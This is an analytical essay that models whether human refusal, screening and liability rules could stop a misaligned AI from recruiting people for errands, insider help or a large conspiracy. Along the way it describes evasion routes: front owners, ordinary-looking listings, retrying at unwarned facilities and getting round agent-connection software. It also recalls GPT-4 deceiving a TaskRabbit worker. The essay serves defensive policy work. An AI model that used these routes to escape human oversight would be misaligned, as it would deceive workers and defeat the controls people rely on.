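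This kind of detection works best when an AI does something unusual, such as paying hundreds of strangers for unrelated errands. It works less well when the plan looks like ordinary business, such as a company leasing a site, hiring builders and buying servers for a data centre. Investigators would have to ask who owned the company and where its money came from. If the official owner was a person who had lent the AI their name, investigators could question that person, who could decide to become an informant.

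## Three plans worked through, and what would change the result

Whether human refusal would stop a misaligned AI depends on what help its plan requires. In the three imaginary plans below, the AI needs unwitting people to run errands, one knowing insider, or hundreds of people who know what they are part of. The inputs are invented except where a source is named, so the results show which inputs matter most but are not forecasts.

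### Plan A: twenty ordinary errands

An AI needs twenty small paid jobs done. Each looks harmless, and almost any adult could do it. None of the workers knows that the client is a misaligned AI or that the other jobs exist.

Refusal hardly affects this plan. To fill its twenty jobs, the AI has to make about 200 offers if nine in ten people refuse, and about 2,000 if 99 in 100 do. Even 2,000 is very few compared with the 787,000 profiles that RentAHuman advertises. The people who refuse learn only that somebody wanted an errand run. Even if one in 100,000 of them made a report that led someone to stop the plan, 2,000 offers would carry about a 2% chance of that. Money isn't much of an obstacle either, since twenty jobs at RentAHuman's median offer of $25 would cost $500.

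Work left undone is a bigger problem. If each worker does the job properly 90% of the time, the chance that all twenty jobs succeed at the first attempt is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If the AI can recognise failures and hire one replacement for each failed job, the chance rises to 82%, and with up to two replacements it is 98%. The result depends mostly on whether the AI can check the work and has time to get it redone. If all twenty jobs had to happen on the same afternoon, the chance would stay near 12%.

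Screening could also stop the plan. If each listing had an independent 1% chance of leading the site's staff to discover the whole plan, the chance that they would discover it would be 18%. At 5% per listing, it would be 64%. Making the site better at connecting related listings would do far more to stop the plan than persuading most of the workers to refuse.

### Plan B: one insider among 300

Suppose instead that an AI needs the knowing help of one person at a facility with 300 vetted staff, any of whom could provide it. If the willing share is one in 1,000, the chance that at least one of the 300 is willing is 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26%.

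The AI still has to find that person. Suppose it approaches the staff one at a time in random order, and 1% of refusals lead to a report that stops the plan. After each approach, the AI has either found its helper, been stopped, or moved on to the next person. If w is the willing share, c the share of refusals that stop the plan and n the number of staff, the chance that the AI finds a helper in time is

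w(1 − x^n) / (1 − x), where x = (1 − w)(1 − c)

With these inputs, the chance is 8.8%. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Chance that enough willing people exist | Chance that the AI finds them before a report stops it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 8.8% |
| Willing share of 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 0.9% |
| Willing share of 1 in 100 | 95% | 50% |
| 3,000 staff | 95% | 9.1% |
| 0.1% of refusals stop the plan | 26% | 23% |
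| 10% of refusals stop the plan | 26% | 1% |
| The plan needs two insiders | 3.7% | 0.7% |

The result depends heavily on the willing share and the reports, but hardly on the number of staff. Among 3,000 staff, at least one person is almost certainly willing, but a report would usually stop the AI long before it had asked everyone. In a very large pool, the chance of success is close to w/(w + c), which doesn't depend on the size of the pool.

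This assumes that one successful report ends the whole plan. If a report ended only the attempt at one facility, and the AI could try again at another that hadn't been warned, it would have a 60% chance of success across ten facilities with 300 staff each. Whether facilities warn each other could therefore matter more than how many people work at each one.

The AI would also do better if it didn't have to search at random. If it somehow knew that any willing person must be among 30 particular members of staff, its chance would rise from 8.8% to about 23%. But an insider who agreed to help might fail at the task or lose their nerve. If half of those who agreed did so, the AI's chance would fall from 8.8% to 4.4%.

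The willing share is also the input that nobody can estimate well. About one in 160,000 Americans with security clearances spied mainly for money, and that rate would give the AI less than a 0.1% chance of success. If 7% of the Israelis whom Iran approached accepted, that rate would give it an 88% chance. Neither group closely resembles vetted staff who receive an offer from an AI, so any claim that this plan would or wouldn't work depends mostly on an assumed willing share.

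### Plan C: 500 people who know

In the last plan, 500 people knowingly work for an AI for two years. If each has an independent 1% chance per year of exposing it, the chance that the plan stays secret is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%.

| Change | Chance that the plan stays secret |
|---|---|
| None | 0.004% |
| 50 people instead of 500 | 37% |
| One month instead of two years | 66% |
| A yearly exposure chance of 0.1% per person | 37% |
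| Only one leak in ten leads anyone to act | 37% |
| Only ten of the 500 know the purpose | 74% |

Critics who argue from a plan like this that large conspiracies are hopeless should be careful about assuming the 1% rate. At Grimes's highest estimate, 245 in a million per year, 500 people would have a 78% chance of keeping the secret for two years. An AI's paid helpers would probably be less discreet, but nobody has measured by how much.

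Recruiting 500 people may be harder than keeping them quiet. If only 2% of those approached accepted, about 24,500 people would refuse. Even if each refusal had only a one in 1,000 chance of leading someone to stop the plan, the chance that none of them would is about one in 44 billion. If half accepted, there would be only about 500 refusals, and that chance would rise to 61%. The AI would therefore need a group that already wanted to help, such as a devoted following.

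The last row of the table changes the kind of help the plan needs. It assumes that the other 490 people are unwitting and that each has a one in 10,000 chance per year of noticing something and exposing the plan. A proponent of such a plan should explain how so many people could do the work without understanding it, and a critic should look for jobs where that is impossible.

### Proof of who is asking

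We can judge protective measures by which of these inputs they change. Making clients prove who they are would mainly reduce unwitting help. Suppose the AI in plan B didn't need a knowing insider, and each of the 300 staff had a 1% chance of carrying out a plausible request without checking where it came from. The chance that at least one would comply is 95%. If a reliable identity check cut each person's chance to 0.01%, the chance that at least one would comply would fall to 3%.

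The European Union has gone furthest towards requiring AI systems to identify themselves. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required those who develop AI systems and put them on the market to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

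Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) apply this duty to AI agents. An agent must disclose that it is artificial and who it is acting for. A notice in the terms and conditions is not enough, and the agent must also say what it is when asked. Under these rules, OpenAI would have had to design GPT-4 to give the TaskRabbit worker a true answer. Conventus Law, commenting on a draft, points out that the AI Act never uses the word "agent", so the guidelines go further than its text.

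These duties bind the provider, and a misaligned AI might not behave as its provider designed it to. They also cover only direct contact, so if a human contractor passes on an AI's instructions, the workers may never learn that the instructions came from an AI.

Verifiable credentials would be harder to get around than a statement from the AI. The guidelines suggest that agents could use digital wallets to prove their identity and permissions, but don't require it. A missing credential would be a good reason to refuse a request if every legitimate agent had one, but it means little while few do.

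The guidelines also exempt AI systems that the law authorises for criminal investigations, including undercover work. Someone who received an offer from a supposed rogue AI therefore couldn't rule out that it was working for the police, which might deter some knowing helpers.

American rules on AI at work are mostly written on the assumption that the employer is human. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) describes rules in several places that require employers to tell workers or applicants about the AI tools they use. Colorado's rule takes effect in January 2027, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). Illinois has required notice of AI in hiring, firing and similar decisions since January 2026, as WashU Law's *Labor* explains. But telling applicants that software will rank their CVs is different from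 telling them that they would be working for an AI.

California now bars employers from using AI to fire or discipline workers without human oversight, but people there may still work for an AI, as Kobie (2026) notes in *California bans firing by 'robo boss'*. Illinois considered a bill closer to the European rule, which would have required businesses to tell consumers when they might mistake an AI agent for a person. The bill failed, according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), and would not have covered workers.

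ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) describes terms that Upwork, a large job site, introduced on 30 June for an invitation-only trial in which users can connect AI agents to their accounts. Job posts and messages written by an agent must carry a label. Only the user can make contracts or move money, and the user is responsible for whatever the agent does. If plan A went through this system, a person would have to approve all twenty hires, though someone who trusted the agent might approve them without much thought. The limits apply only to agents that connect in the official way.

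### Screening task listings

Mehta and Deshkumar tested whether simple rules could have caught the abusive listings on RentAHuman. They wrote seven, using keywords and numerical thresholds, and ran them on the 303 listings they had already labelled. The rules flagged 52 listings (17.2%). The researchers had labelled 51 of these as abusive, and the other was a false positive. The rule for listings offering many places at low pay flagged the most, 35, including the false positive. Another flagged 18 listings that moved contact or payment off the site.

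This was an easy test, because Mehta and Deshkumar knew what the abusive listings looked like when they wrote the rules and didn't try the rules on new data. They also counted two borderline listings as abusive only on a second look, after the rules had flagged them, and didn't count obvious spam or test posts as false positives. The result shows that crude abuse was easy to spot on a new site that seemed to have no moderation, but not how well the rules would work against someone who expected them. Mehta and Deshkumar call the rules a minimum baseline, not a complete defence.

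The rules would probably do little against plan A. If its twenty listings looked just like legitimate ones, the rules should flag them at about the same rate, which was one in 252 in this test. The chance of flagging at least one would be about 8%. A moderator who read the flagged listing would see an ordinary errand and probably let it through.

Mehta and Deshkumar also recommend measures that don't depend on the wording of a listing. Sites could limit how quickly an account can post, tell workers when a listing came from software, and require a person to approve listings above a certain level of risk. A posting limit would hinder an AI that needed thousands of errands much more than one that needed twenty. They also recommend that the software connecting agents to these sites block risky kinds of hiring unless a person approves. This could stop an AI before it contacted anyone, as long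 as the AI couldn't change or avoid that software.

### Two-person approval and help for informants

A facility can require two people to approve any critical action. In plan B, this cuts the chance that enough willing people exist from 26% to 3.7%. The AI's chance of finding them before a report stops it falls from 8.8% to 0.7%. If each person could act only with one fixed partner, both members of at least one of the 150 pairs would have to be willing, and the chance of that would be about 0.015%. The protection is weaker if a shared grievance makes colleagues willing at the same time.

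Requiring a second person's approval also protects less if that person approves without looking. If one in five did, the AI could succeed with one knowing insider and one careless approver, and its chance of success would be at least 1.8%. Krook similarly warns that people who supervise AI systems may come to depend on the AI and stop questioning it.

Rewards and protection for informants would increase the number of reports. In plan B, doubling the share of refusals that stop the plan, from 1% to 2%, would reduce the AI's chance of success from 8.8% to 4.8%. Halving the share of people willing to help would have almost the same effect, reducing it to 4.6%. Employers who can't tell which staff secretly sympathise with an AI can still make reporting safe and easy.

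Rewards could have an even larger effect on plan C, where hundreds of people have something to report. If a reward and a promise of lenient treatment raised each person's yearly chance of exposing the plan from 0.1% to 0.5%, the chance of the plan staying secret would drop from 37% to 0.7%. If only the first person to come forward received leniency, each participant would also have to worry that someone else would report first. But rewards also attract false reports, and the measure would fail if investigators received so many that they missed the true ones.

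### Krook's proposals on liability

Legal duties could give people a reason to prevent harm or to ask questions. Krook considers whether the user, the AI, the developer and the hired worker would each be liable, mostly under UK law, in the five scenarios where an AI agent hires people for a crime. Of the 20 answers, Krook counts only one clear yes, for a user who deliberately orders the crime. Ten depend on what the person knew, intended or neglected, and nine are no. Five of those nine concern the AI itself, so the count makes the gap in the law look somewhat larger than it is.

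Krook considers punishing AIs directly but rejects the idea as impractical. If a court punished one copy, the user could start another. If it punished the whole model, it would also punish copies that had done nothing.

Krook proposes strict liability for users when the risks are common knowledge, so they could be held liable without proof of intent or carelessness. One possible model is the UK law on dangerous animals, which makes keepers responsible for harm done by an animal they knew to be dangerous. Krook would also make it an offence to deliberately bypass an AI's safety limits.

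Krook objects to both ideas. A user may have had no reason to think an agent was dangerous if it had always behaved well, and a ban on bypassing safety limits could punish researchers who do it to find flaws. Requiring a person to approve an agent's decisions would not solve the problem either, because agents make hundreds of them and it is often unclear in advance which are critical.

Krook proposes judging an AI developer's state of mind by its systems and policies, as Australian law can do with companies. A company that released an agent without proper testing could then count as reckless even if no single employee had foreseen the crime. Krook also proposes strict liability for developers whose agents create risks to society as a whole, as with chemicals that leak into waterways. Under ordinary negligence law, developers could argue that they followed accepted industry practice, or that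 a user who bypassed the safeguards caused the harm. Krook acknowledges an argument that strict liability would add little because researchers are already trying to make AI safe.

Of these ideas, developer liability seems the most useful against a misaligned AI, since the AI's user may have meant no harm and the people working for it may not have known about its plan. Liability would give developers more reason to watch what their agents do, which could expose a plan even if no helper reported it. But a company that would have to pay for all the damage might also be tempted to hide an AI's escape.

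Workers' criminal liability now depends on what they know. Krook suggests courts may come to expect reasonable care from people who work for AI agents, so that someone who accepted a huge transfer of money without checking could be negligent. Krook would also apply strict liability to workers for commonly known risks. These changes would make little difference in plan A, because a careful worker would find nothing suspicious about the errand. They could even do harm if a worker later realised what the errand was for but was too afraid of prosecution to tell the police. Any new duty on workers should therefore come with protection for those who report.

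The civil law is unsettled too. An AI can't be a party to a contract, so JURIST raises the question of whether a worker's contract is with the agent's developer, the account's owner or the platform. Krook discusses a proposal to tie every agent to an identified person who would be responsible for what it did. Workers could then sue that person and investigators could question them, though an agent that lost one identity might obtain another.

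### Common errors

People who use the argument often multiply the share of people willing to help by the world's population. One in 1,000 of eight billion people is eight million, but the same share of the 300 people who work at the facility in plan B is 0.3. A larger population doesn't make the search safer either. If one person in 10,000 were willing and 1% of refusals stopped the plan, an AI that asked people at random would have about a 1% chance of finding a helper before being stopped, whether it could reach a million people or eight billion.

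Another error is to count every willing person as competent. If only 60 of the 300 staff could do what the AI needed, the chance that at least one of them was willing would be 5.8%, not 26%. Incompetence also makes a plan harder to keep secret, because the AI has to recruit more people. If only one recruit in five could do the work in plan C, the AI would need 2,500 recruits to get 500 useful ones. With a yearly exposure chance of 0.1% per person, the chance of keeping the plan secret would fall from 37% to 0.7%.

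Even an imperfect barrier can reduce the danger. In plan B, the AI's 8.8% chance of success is still serious, but if nobody refused, it would succeed with the first person it asked. Combining barriers can reduce the chance further. Two-person approval alone reduces it from 8.8% to 0.7%, and doubling the share of refusals that stop the plan alone reduces it to 4.8%. Together, the two measures reduce it to about 0.2%.
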